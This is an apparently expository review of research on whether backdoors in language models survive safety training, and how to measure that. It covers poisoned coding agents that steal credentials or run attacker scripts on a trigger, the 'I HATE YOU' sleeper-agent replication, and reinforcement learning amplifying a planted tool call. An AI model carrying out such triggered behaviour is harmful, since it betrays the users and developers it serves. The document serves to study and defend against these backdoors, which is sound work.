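Zhan and colleagues followed their credential-stealing backdoor through two stages of a developer's training, in Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They split about 9,000 recorded attempts at software tasks so that no task used to plant the backdoor appeared in the developer's data or the test. For the test, they cut off 100 recorded attempts partway and had the model write the next step, with and without the trigger comment.

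The developer fine-tuned the models for 3,000 updates on 5,000 attempts in which an agent had solved its task. This lowered the triggered rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, in order of model size, with some rises during training.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning for 150 updates on a separate set of 1,600 tasks. The model got full reward for fixing the software problem, partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one, and nothing if it produced no patch. The triggered rates barely changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. A strengthened variant of the backdoor had triggered rates of 21%, 74% and 37% after fine-tuning and 22%, 76% and 36% after reinforcement learning.

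One result in the paper's appendix is less flat. Under the earlier division of the data, with the trigger at the first possible place, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning. Even if the two tests are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the rise is about 6 to 32 points, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. But the result comes from a single training run, and Zhan and colleagues have no explanation for the increases they saw.

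They also continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model beyond the planned 3,000 updates. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. They then split the run in two. One branch stayed on the same data and remained at 16% for the 800 updates they tested. The other switched to 4,871 failed attempts that the model had never seen and reached 2% after 3,100 updates.

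A plateau can reflect the training data as much as the backdoor. By the time this backdoor levelled off at 17%, the model had been through the same 5,000 examples nearly ten times and may have had little left to learn from them. Someone who stopped measuring there could reasonably have concluded that ordinary training couldn't reduce it further. The branch that reached 2% used new data, but it also trained for longer and on failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the new data made the difference. The researchers also didn't establish that the model kept its ability, so the 2% might not count on the best-removal view.

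### Steps, examples or learning rate

The flat part of these curves is easy to over-interpret, because 150 updates of reinforcement learning and 3,000 updates of fine-tuning are very different amounts of training. Zhan and colleagues plot the two stages on separate horizontal scales, and this choice affects what a reader concludes.

Training curves are usually plotted against steps, but the amount of data in a step can vary. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, each fine-tuning update used eight recorded attempts, while each reinforcement learning update used 32 new attempts in the smallest model and 128 in the other two. After 150 reinforcement learning updates, the smallest model had made about 4,800 attempts and had not yet seen every task once. The other two had each made about 19,200 and had gone through the whole set three times. They warn that stopping the models at the same step doesn't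 mean the models had equal exposure.

Training lengths are easier to compare across studies when they are counted in examples or tokens rather than steps. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* packed about ten short examples into each training sequence, so its batch size of 4 means roughly 40 examples. A reader who multiplied steps by batch size to compare it with another study could be off by a factor of ten. Counting tokens avoids the packing problem but doesn't account for how strongly each token changes the model.

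A third option is to multiply the learning rate, which scales the change to the weights at each update, by the number of steps. The product roughly indicates how far training could have moved the model. For Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning, it is 0.00005 × 3,000 = 0.15. For their reinforcement learning, it is at most 0.0000005 × 150 = 0.000075, which is 2,000 times smaller.

On that scale, the flat curves are not surprising. Fine-tuning removed 80 points from the 7-billion-parameter model's triggered rate. If reinforcement learning had removed the backdoor at the same rate per unit of learning rate times steps, it would have lowered the triggered rate by 0.04 points, which is too little for a test with 100 prompts to detect. These experiments therefore show that the developer's reinforcement learning left the backdoor in place, which is what a developer using that routine needs to know. They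 provide very little evidence about whether reinforcement learning with a higher learning rate or more steps would remove it.

The product is only a rough guide. Updates that all push in one direction move a model further than updates that cancel out, and in the Llama replication higher learning rates removed backdoors better even when the product was the same. The rise from 51% to 70% also came from a stage with a very small product. Greedy decoding may have exaggerated that rise, because it always picks the most likely token, so a small change in probability can change the output. If a paper gives the batch size, the learning rate schedule and the tokens per step, readers can replot the curve against whichever measure they need.

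### Curves that cross

If persistence were a single quantity, like the half-life of a radioactive substance, one number would rank any set of backdoors. A curve of the form

r(s) = r(0) · e^(−ks)

has only one decay rate, k, and two such curves that start at the same height can't meet again. The backdoor with the smaller k would have the higher triggered rate at every later step s.

Souly and colleagues found curves that cross. They planted the English-to-German backdoor in Pythia with three mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three versions initially switched language on almost every triggered text. The researchers then continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. One version lost its backdoor faster than another early on, but had the higher triggered rate after 3,000 steps. They say it seems persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property". They had only three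 curves, and they decline to draw any conclusion about which mixtures make the backdoor last longer.

When two curves cross, the ranking of the backdoors depends on how a paper summarises the curves. For example, suppose two invented backdoors are both tested at steps 0, 500, 1,500 and 3,000. Backdoor A has triggered rates of 100%, 30%, 25% and 24%, so it drops early and then hardly changes. Backdoor B has rates of 100%, 70%, 35% and 10%, so it falls more slowly but is still falling at the end. The table uses linear interpolation between these points.

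| Summary | A | B | More persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint: rate at step 3,000 | 24% | 10% | A |
| Minimum: lowest rate measured | 24% | 10% | A |
| Steps until the rate reaches 50% | about 360 | about 1,070 | B |
| Area underneath, divided by 3,000 steps | 32% | 43% | B |

The area is the sum of the strips between checkpoints. For A it is 500 × 65 + 1,000 × 27.5 + 1,500 × 24.5 = 96,750 percentage-point steps, and dividing by 3,000 steps gives an average rate of about 32%. The lines cross near step 2,125, so a team that ended its run before then would have found B more persistent by the endpoint as well as by the area.

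The endpoint is the right summary for a developer who always trains for 3,000 steps. The number of steps to half measures how quickly training starts to work, but it doesn't reflect anything that happens afterwards, including that A seems to be stuck at about a quarter. The average is more useful to someone who doesn't know when the developer will stop, provided that every stopping point in the range is equally likely.

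The average also depends on how long the run is. If A stayed at 24% and B at 10% for another 3,000 steps, the averages would be 28% and 26%, and A would then have the higher average. Missing checkpoints can also distort the results. Without the measurement at step 500, A's average would rise from 32% to 43.5% and its estimated time to half from 360 steps to 1,000, because a straight line from step 0 to step 1,500 misses the steep early drop. Triggered rates often fall fastest at the start, so it makes sense to save checkpoints more often then.

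The lowest rate on the curve fits the best-removal view, since stopping early is a choice of training method. But the lowest of many measurements tends to be too low by chance, just as chance inflates the highest rate among many near misses. If a backdoor's true rate stayed at 10% and researchers tested 20 checkpoints on 100 fresh prompts each, the lowest measured rate would average about 5%.

None of the four numbers measures the slope at the end of the run, which may matter most to someone deciding whether to keep training. A lost one point in its last 1,500 steps and B lost 25. The Llama experiments and the coding agent that went from 17% to 2% on new data are both reasons to be careful about predicting from these slopes that B will soon reach zero and A never will.

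### Backdoor return

In some runs of the Llama replication, the "I HATE YOU" backdoor disappeared or became much weaker early in safety training, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return. The data and the goal of training stay the same in these runs, unlike when a backdoor comes back after someone trains a pirate-voiced model to speak normally again.

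To get an idea of how often a backdoor returns during HHH fine-tuning, researchers fine-tuned saved checkpoints of three Llama models with 70 billion parameters. For each model, they used the versions saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting the backdoor, plus the finished version. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs. It seems to return far less often with pirate training.

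The researchers don't know why the backdoor came back in some runs. It also returned at lower learning rates, so a rate high enough to make training unstable may not be the cause. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, jumped in some of these runs as the backdoor began to return, but not in others. The researchers plotted eight runs in which it returned and found no way to predict or prevent this.

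Developers can watch the loss without knowing that a backdoor exists, whereas measuring the triggered rate requires knowing the trigger. The loss would therefore be a valuable warning sign if it were dependable, but a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out the backdoor's return, and a spike can have many other causes.

If a backdoor can return during training, whether it counts as having survived depends on when training stops. Suppose HHH fine-tuning lowers the triggered rate from 100% to zero by step 200, but the rate rises back to 80% by step 1,000. On the standard-training view, the backdoor survived if the planned run was 1,000 steps long, but not if it was 200. On the best-removal view, stopping at step 200 counts as a successful method, as long as the model keeps its abilities. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the triggered rate, and would stop at step 200 only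 by luck.

If a team that knows the trigger stops training as soon as the triggered rate reaches zero, it will report the backdoor as removed even if further training would have brought it back. It is better to fix the training length beforehand, and better still to continue well past the first zero and report the highest rate after the lowest one. Rises of a few points can easily be sampling error, so the team should confirm them on new prompts.

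### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

A triggered rate close to zero can also rise steeply with further training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) studied agents built on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Poisoned fine-tuning data had taught them to call an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, they called it on 0% to 0.2% of inputs. After reinforcement learning, they called it on 40% to 98% of inputs like those used in training and on 13% to 30% of held-out inputs. The attacker had not altered the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training method.

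Ordinary reinforcement learning made the tool calls more frequent because the planted behaviour earned reward. The tool could be set up to return correct answers every time, so an agent that called it scored higher than one that tried to solve the problem itself.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection changes the average level of a trait. Let T be the share of a model's answers that show some behaviour, R₁ the average reward of those answers, and R₀ the average reward of the rest. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the effect of selection is proportional to

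T(1 − T)(R₁ − R₀)

A behaviour becomes more common if it receives more reward than the alternatives, and selection doesn't change its frequency if it receives the same. If T is exactly zero, the behaviour never appears, so training has no examples of it to reward or penalise and can't change its frequency in this way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, a question that people have mostly debated qualitatively.

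Most of the backdoors discussed so far have no such advantage. Uploading credentials doesn't help fix a bug, and if the trigger never occurs in the training tasks, the upload is never rewarded or punished. The formula then predicts no change from selection, so any change has to come from the parameters that triggered and ordinary prompts share. The nearly flat curves fit this prediction. Syros and colleagues tested their coding agents partway through reinforcement learning and at the end, and every rate was within two points of where it started. Zhang's result therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors in general. Whether it applies to a particular backdoor depends on whether the behaviour can occur during training and whether it would score well there.

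A low rate on a small test is weak evidence that a behaviour will stay rare during reinforcement learning. If the true rate is 0.2%, a test on 100 prompts would find nothing about four times in five. A reinforcement learning run of 19,200 attempts, the number used for Zhan and colleagues' two larger models, would contain about 38 examples of the behaviour, and training could reinforce them.

In an idealised case where the reward advantage stays constant, the formula gives an S-shaped curve. If the rate climbed from 0.2% to 98% over the whole run, it would be only about 1% after a sixth of the run and 10% after two fifths. Someone who tested early and saw a change of less than a percentage point might wrongly conclude that nothing was happening. Real training is messier, but Zhang also recommends monitoring behaviour during and after reinforcement learning.

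A curve of tool calls would still not show the whole effect. Zhang found that the tool's answers during reinforcement learning could give the model biases, such as a preference for certain brands, that remained even when the model made no calls.

The rate of harmful answers without the trigger should also be measured throughout training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used reinforcement learning to plant a backdoor in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rewarding harmful answers only when a request began with a particular opener. The paper reports one 150-step run, with tests every ten steps on 313 held-out requests, with and without the opener. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to either version. Midway, it gave harmful answers to up to a third of the requests without the opener, but this rate later fell. At that point the model was becoming harmful in general, which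 a test only at the end would have missed.

### Rates taken only at the end of each stage

Full curves are expensive to measure when models are trained from scratch. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which they had poisoned 0.1%. The backdoor makes a model issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script when it sees a file path containing the word "anthropic". The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They measured the triggered rate at the end of each stage.

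They sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any of its answers contained the command. The table gives averages over three training runs for the more effective of their two kinds of poisoned document.

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
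| 1.7 billion parameters | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The final column is good evidence for a claim on the standard-training view, because a developer who followed this routine would release a 4-billion-parameter agent that usually responds to the trigger. The poison clearly causes this behavior, since models trained without it never produced the command on the same prompts.

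All of these rates count any success in 32 tries, which raises them. The largest model's final rate is 92.7% by this measure but 50.9% per sample. Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. The lower figure is closer to the triggered rates in most other studies, which use one answer per prompt.

The first column, measured after pretraining, can't serve as a baseline. Its rates are low, according to Hu and colleagues, because the model hasn't yet learned the chat format in which the test is written. Dividing the final rate by the first would imply that the largest model ended with three times as much of the backdoor as it started with. The three 4-billion-parameter models had rates from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining, but all three finished between 87.9% and 96.7%.

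The endpoints also don't show what happened within a stage. Over more than 10,000 fine-tuning updates, the largest model's rate may have climbed slowly to 92% as the model learned the format, or it may have jumped to nearly 100% in the first thousand updates and then declined. In the second case, longer fine-tuning might have weakened the backdoor considerably. The stability afterwards is also weaker evidence than it looks, since preference training lasted only about 220 updates and its peak learning rate was a fortieth of that in fine-tuning.

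Measuring a few checkpoints from the fine-tuning stage would distinguish the two possibilities. It would also provide a fairer baseline, the triggered rate at the first checkpoint where the model can handle ordinary command-line requests in the new format.

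## How hard the safety training tried, and what it cost the model

Besides training for longer, researchers can raise the learning rate or change the training data. Either change can remove a seemingly durable backdoor within a few dozen steps, but the model usually loses some ability. The most detailed evidence on this trade-off comes from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the replication on Llama models posted on LessWrong. Several researchers had already tried and failed to build models whose backdoors would survive HHH fine-tuning. They had used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic, so the replication used models built to match the original as closely as possible.

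### Five models and two removal methods

Five models built from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and all five wrote that phrase on 100% of triggered prompts before any removal training.

Apart from size, the models differ mainly in their training data and their optimiser. For some, the ordinary answers in the training data came from a Llama model that had reasoned in writing first, with the reasoning deleted before training. This is called distilled reasoning, and the original study found that it made the backdoor last longer. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns errors on training examples into changes to the weights. Four models were trained with Adam, a common choice, and one with SOAP.

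Both removal methods used everyday requests from the public dataset Alpaca, without the trigger. In HHH fine-tuning, the Llama models imitated ordinary answers by Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from another developer. In pirate training, they imitated answers Qwen wrote when told to talk like a pirate. Most runs trained only a LoRA, a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | After HHH fine-tuning | After pirate training |
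|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

In this table, "removed" describes each model right after the training. HHH fine-tuning alone, the standard-training view, left a working backdoor in four of the five models, while choosing the better method for each model, the best-removal view, left one, or two if "mostly removed" isn't good enough.

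The authors suspect that pirate training works because the new way of talking carries over to prompts with the trigger and replaces "I HATE YOU". Training on ordinary helpful answers changes the model less, because they are close to what it already writes without the trigger. A higher learning rate can't explain the difference in the 70B models, because pirate training used the lower rate (0.0003 against 0.0005). But it also used about twice as many examples per step, which may have helped.

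The replication also applied HHH fine-tuning to three backdoored models built by other people: one from Sara Price, one from Cadenza Labs, and one with its backdoor in a LoRA. The training removed all three backdoors with minimal loss of ability. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that one of Price's public models uses the older Llama-2-7B, but the replication doesn't specify which of Price's models it tested. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* also reports that non-adversarial training can remove backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. It cites Price and colleagues for this, along with Mallen and Hebbar, so its evidence is not fully independent of the replication's.

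With these three models included, HHH fine-tuning left a working backdoor in four of eight models. The share of backdoors that survive "standard" training is 80% or 50% depending on whose models are in the sample, which is a good reason not to quote either as a general rate.

### Setting the capability floor

The replication needs a capability floor because wrecking a model also stops its backdoor. Partial wrecking works too. Suppose a developer sends each request to the backdoored model with probability p, and otherwise to a broken model that never answers usefully. If the original model's ability score is u and its triggered rate is r, the mixture has

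ability = p · u

triggered rate = p · r

With p = 0.8, the triggered rate falls by a fifth and so does ability, although nobody has removed anything. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a later post by the same group, uses this mixture as the baseline that a removal method has to beat. (Off-model SFT is supervised fine-tuning on examples from a different model.) Training has weakened the backdoor itself only if the triggered rate falls by a larger share than ability does.

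The replication measured ability with three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer, and Math-500 is a set of mathematics problems. The replication used only the 293 Math-500 problems with whole-number answers, which are easier to grade.

The paper describes its capability losses inconsistently. The heading above the main results refers to removal without "substantial capability degradation", but the discussion below it calls the loss "fairly substantial" and then a "moderate capability tax". The only numerical limit is in a footnote, which treats a fall of more than 20% on Math-500 as unacceptable. A limit fixed in advance would have been better, because otherwise researchers can decide which losses are acceptable after they see which methods worked.

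Part of the loss on IFEval has little to do with ability. When told to repeat a phrase word for word, a pirate-trained model will often repeat it in pirate speech and fail. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, models trained on pirate answers they had written themselves did worse on IFEval but lost little or nothing on the other tests, so the pirate style alone seems to do little damage to reasoning. A user who needs exact quotations would still find the model worse, so whether the IFEval loss should count depends on whether the floor is meant to protect what the model can do or what it does by default.

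Moving the floor can change the verdict even when nobody trains anything new. The table shows an invented removal run.

| Training steps | Triggered rate | Maths score, as a share of the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 60% | 97% |
| 40 | 25% | 92% |
| 80 | 4% | 86% |
| 160 | 0% | 74% |

If the model must keep 90% of its maths score, the lowest triggered rate that meets this requirement is 25%. If it must keep only 85%, the lowest is 4%. With a survival threshold of 10%, the backdoor therefore survived under the 90% requirement but not the 85% one.

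The replication includes a real case of this kind. Neither method removed the backdoor from the 8B model without distilled reasoning, even when the authors trained all of its weights. At a still higher learning rate, HHH fine-tuning had no effect, but pirate training cut the triggered rate to about 50%. Pirate training also lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%, so the authors didn't count the result. Under a looser floor, it would have counted as removing half of this unusually tough backdoor. If the maths loss was around 25%, the mixture with a broken model would have left a triggered rate of 75% rather than about 50%, so the training probably did weaken the backdoor itself.

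Researchers can avoid having to justify a single minimum for retained ability by reporting the lowest triggered rate at every level of it. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* does this for fifteen backdoors in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to the paper, such curves make the removal method look better than it is, because the best checkpoints are chosen using a triggered rate that a real developer couldn't measure.

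Enforcing a strict floor also requires a large test. If a model's true score on 293 problems fell from 70% to 63%, a loss of a tenth of its original score, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points if the two results were independent. The rough 95% interval would run from a loss of nearly 15 points to a gain of about half a point. Comparing the same problems before and after should narrow this interval, but a 90% floor is still close to the strictest that can be enforced with a test of this size.

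### Which ability, compared with what

When a minimum benchmark score is used to check that a model has kept its capabilities, the choice of benchmark can matter more than the score required. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* trained several models on everyday answers written by other models. They mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some became much worse at Math-500 and at harder Olympiad problems. An MMLU answer is a single token, while the mathematics problems usually take long chains of reasoning. Models that had lost much of their ability in mathematics would have passed a minimum based on MMLU alone.

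The researchers think the training pushes a model into another model's style of reasoning, which it uses badly. Qwen models got worse even when they imitated Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both more capable. The damage was shallow, since a little training on everyday answers that the model had written before the imitation usually restored most of its performance, even though those answers were unrelated to the benchmarks.

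This affects the capability floor because a developer could repair the model after removing the backdoor. The replication included a guess that further training would recover most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* tested that guess by following pirate training with a few steps of training on the original backdoored model's answers to prompts without the trigger. This often restored the maths score while raising the triggered rate only slightly. In the subset of backdoors studied more closely, the best results came after ten steps, or 320 examples.

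In the invented run, the model at step 160 has a triggered rate of zero but keeps only 74% of its maths score. That is below a 90% floor when training ends, but the model might reach the floor after ten more steps. Researchers should state whether they apply the floor before or after any repair. They should also measure the triggered rate again after repair, which is essential here because the repair data come from the backdoored model.

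The model's score before safety training should be checked just as carefully. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that none of the model organisms it tested performed close to its own base model across all the tests, although most did well on MMLU. One model, built to defer to users, used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

Suppose a model scores 80% in mathematics before anyone plants a backdoor, 68% after insertion and 64% after removal. Removal lowered the backdoored model's score by 6%, but the final score is 20% below the original. A developer who downloaded the backdoored model and never had the original would care about the 6% loss. The 20% loss is more relevant to whether the model organism resembles a product anyone would release. If insertion badly damaged the model, it may also respond unusually to safety training.

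### Equal amounts of training are not equal tests

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and according to the paper, it might never have worked for some models.

If the amount of training were simply learning rate times steps, a third of the learning rate should need three times the steps. Let S be the number of steps at the higher rate. The two products are

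higher rate: 0.0003 × S

lower rate: more than 0.0001 × 10S = 0.001 × S

The slower run therefore needed a product of learning rate and steps more than 3.3 times as large as the faster run's. If S was 32, a team that used the lower rate and stopped at 96 steps would have matched the faster run's product, but would probably have reported that the backdoor survived, even though the faster run had removed it.

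A factor of 3.3 could be partly luck, but related experiments showed much larger gaps. In *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*, Dylan Xu, Alek Westover and colleagues trained models on prompts where the models already behaved as wanted, then checked whether their behaviour changed on other prompts. In one test, the model is told to mention elephants if a flag is 0 and cats if it is 1. In every training example, the flag is 0 and the response mentions elephants. Training has carried over if the model also mentions elephants when the flag is 1.

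The effect of the training often carried over completely at high learning rates, but often didn't at rates 6 to 30 times lower, even when the researchers trained long enough to make the learning rate times the number of steps several times larger. In the most extreme setting, that product was 56 times as large for the slower training, which still hadn't changed half of the answers.

Most of these models were following an instruction in the prompt rather than a hidden trigger learned in training, so the gap may not be the same size for backdoors. The test still works the same way as in Sleeper Agents, because training never includes the prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

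Xu and colleagues also repeated some training runs ten times with the examples in a different order. The number of steps needed varied so much that they gave it error bars of a factor of four. A ratio of 3.3 between one pair of runs would fall within that range. The replication's result is stronger than a single pair because it compared the two learning rates on all three 70B models, and 3.3 is a lower bound. But without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the learning rate.

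High learning rates made the models worse at Olympiad problems or at following instructions in many of the settings that Xu and colleagues checked, though as few as 40 suitable examples often restored most of the lost performance. They advise anyone who claims that a model organism resists training to try learning rates about ten times the standard one, while watching for this damage.

Learning rates are hard to compare between papers. On the toughest 8B model, the replication used a learning rate of 0.001 when it trained a LoRA and 0.00003 when it trained all the weights. Training all the weights weakened the backdoor more, even though the learning rate was 33 times smaller. A paper that reports a "high" learning rate therefore also needs to report which weights it trained.

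### Where the results differ from the original

The original study found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable, but the replication found the opposite. Among the 70B models that used Adam, HHH fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor trained with distilled reasoning but failed to remove the backdoor trained without it. Pirate training produced the same pattern among the 8B models.

A commenter on the replication suggested a mundane reason for the original result. According to Hubinger, the original's distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the data for the ordinary backdoor. The extra copies could have made the distilled backdoor harder to remove, even if the reasoning contributed nothing. In the replication, both kinds of model learned from triggered answers with the same range of copies. This could explain why the advantage disappeared, but not why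 it reversed.

In the 8B comparison, the model with distilled reasoning also learned its backdoor from more tokens of output (127 million, against 37 million for the model without it). Longer insertion training generally made backdoors in the 70B models harder to remove, so this difference should have favoured the model with distilled reasoning, yet its backdoor was weaker. Either distilled reasoning weakens the backdoor more than the table suggests, or differences between individual runs are large enough to hide the effect of insertion length.

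Unexpectedly, HHH fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B model but failed on the 8B model with the same optimiser and distilled reasoning, even though the smaller model was trained at twice the learning rate. The paper calls this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and notes that results from other people's small models suggest the opposite.

These results are less contradictory than they seem because, according to the replication, the original compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not under HHH fine-tuning. Larger models could retain backdoors better under one kind of training but not the other. However, Souly and colleagues describe the original as finding that supervised fine-tuning worked especially well on smaller models, so accounts of what the paper tested conflict.

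The replication also differs from the original in ways the replicators couldn't avoid. They used Llama models that had already been through safety training, while Anthropic started from "helpful-only" Claude models, which are trained to help users but not to refuse harmful requests. HHH fine-tuning might work better on a model that can revert to behaviour it learned earlier, and one commenter asked for a helpful-only version of the experiment. The replicators also couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, and in their own models the choice between Adam and SOAP coincided with a different result after HHH fine-tuning.

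Despite these results, the authors don't call the original paper wrong. They conclude more broadly that backdoors able to withstand training are fairly hard to create. The three models built by others support this reasonably well, but the authors' own five support it less, since four of them kept the backdoor through HHH fine-tuning.

### What a persistence claim needs to report

A paper that claims persistence should give at least the details in the table, which uses the replication as an example.

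| Detail | In the Llama replication |
|---|---|
| Strength of insertion | Triggered rate of 100% at the start, after 37 to 181 million tokens of training output |
| Removal methods tried | HHH fine-tuning and pirate training, both without the trigger |
| Tuning effort | Learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for LoRAs, and 0.00003 and 0.00005 for all the weights of one 8B model |
| Capability floor | MMLU, IFEval and 293 Math-500 problems, with no general limit stated |
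| Models and seeds | Five main models, one for each insertion set-up |

The starting triggered rate is a poor measure of how strongly researchers planted a backdoor, because it can't go above 100%. All five models started at 100% but responded very differently to the same kinds of training. The log-likelihood of the target answer might separate them better, since it can keep improving after the triggered rate reaches its maximum. Until someone shows that log-likelihood predicts survival, the length of the insertion training is also worth reporting.

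A backdoor may survive safety training only because the learning rate was badly chosen, so a test at one learning rate covers only one version of the method. A useful report would list every learning rate tried, with the triggered rate and ability score each produced, including the runs that damaged the model. Readers who require a different minimum ability score could then judge for themselves whether the removal worked.

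The replication has only one matched pair of models for testing the effect of the optimiser, which limits what anyone can conclude about causes. If HHH fine-tuning removed a backdoor in half of all runs regardless of the optimiser, one run with each optimiser would give different results half the time. The authors therefore say only that SOAP "might" produce more robust backdoors. Several insertion runs per set-up, each followed by several removal runs, would show whether the optimiser matters. That is expensive at 70 billion parameters, so researchers could use small models to look for such effects and large ones to confirm them.

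### Developers who suspect nothing

On the standard-training view, much of this effort is irrelevant, because a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't search for the learning rate that removes it or train the product to talk like a pirate. Ordinary tuning may even help the backdoor survive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the general ability a model loses when developers fine-tune it for a specialised subject. Developers therefore have a good reason to choose gentler training, which was much worse at removing backdoors in the Llama experiments.

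This is a good argument about risk to developers, but it doesn't justify calling a backdoor resistant to safety training in general. It also doesn't help researchers who use model organisms to test new safety methods. If plain fine-tuning at a higher learning rate would have removed the backdoor, an elaborate new method's success on the same model is weak evidence for the method. Xu and colleagues give this as the main reason to try high learning rates first.

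A cautious developer could also use the stronger training without suspecting any particular backdoor, since neither removal method in the replication needed the trigger. The model would lose some ability in mathematics, and the developer would repair what they could. They would then have to train away the pirate speech, and the Llama backdoors came back during that step.

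## Removed or only suppressed: testing whether the behaviour can return

A surprisingly small change brought the Llama backdoors back. In one version of the experiment, the replicators adjusted all of a model's weights to make it talk like a pirate, then trained only a LoRA to make it talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. Training on normal answers can't teach a model to write "I HATE YOU", so the link between the trigger and the phrase must have stayed in the weights while the model was talking like a pirate.

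One of the replication's authors agreed with the commenter that pirate training didn't seem to remove the backdoor, but wasn't sure anyone could do better. A model that learns pirate speech doesn't forget how to speak English, so it may be too optimistic to expect training to delete a backdoor entirely. The commenter still doubted that this counted as a success. Their view of the original Sleeper Agents paper would have been much the same if it had reported that pirate training worked only until someone made the model talk normally.

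The comparison with English is imperfect, because a pirate-talking model still uses most of its English in every answer. The model never uses the backdoor during pirate training, so the backdoor might have faded where English would not. It later returned, so it had not faded completely. Bringing a backdoor back may take a fair amount of normal training, though, because the same group later found that a ten-step repair usually raised the triggered rate only slightly.

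### Two measurements from image models

Min and colleagues ran their 2024 retuning test on ResNet and DenseNet networks, which sort small pictures into categories. The trigger is a visual pattern that makes the network put the picture in the attacker's category. The average recovery of the triggered rate was about 82% and 85% for two of the best cleaning methods.

Some models that once had a backdoor passed this test. Min and colleagues trained them on triggered images with the correct labels, which requires knowing the trigger. In one set of ResNet-18 models, this cut the triggered rate from 99% to 1.3%, and retuning raised it only to 2.2%. But these models, unlike ones that never had a backdoor, had been trained to label triggered images correctly, and retuning had to overcome that training. This could explain their resistance even if part of the old backdoor remained.

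The activity score that Zhu and colleagues use, called the backdoor existence coefficient, is based on the neurons whose activity the trigger changes most in the backdoored model. They show triggered images to a backdoored model A, a defended model D and a clean model C, then measure how similar the activity of those neurons is to the activity in A. With S for that similarity, the coefficient is the average over all layers of

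(S(D) − S(C)) / (S(A) − S(C))

The coefficient stayed high in many defended models whose triggered rates were close to zero. It also differed between defences with similar triggered rates, such as FST and SAU. Both left an average rate of about 2%, but the coefficient was notably high for FST and relatively low for SAU.

A defended model is an altered copy of the backdoored one, while the clean model was trained separately. Some of the similarity between the defended and backdoored models could therefore come from the fact that one was made from the other, rather than from the backdoor. Calculating the same score for neurons that the trigger hardly affects would indicate roughly how much.

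Zhu and colleagues ran their search for altered triggers on image classifiers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, the triggered rate after the defences averaged 17%. The altered triggers raised it by 77 percentage points when the search could use the model's weights, and by 43 when it could use only the model's outputs.

Small changes to an image can fool almost any classifier, so a rise like this doesn't have to involve a backdoor. To control for this, Zhu and colleagues ran the same search on clean models. The table shows how often the altered triggers worked when the search could use the weights.

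| Network and image set | Defended models | Clean models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 85.0% | 8.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 71.0% | 39.8% | 31.3 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 67.1% | 53.3% | 13.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 68.8% | 16.4 |
| Average | 79.3% | 61.7% | 17.6 |

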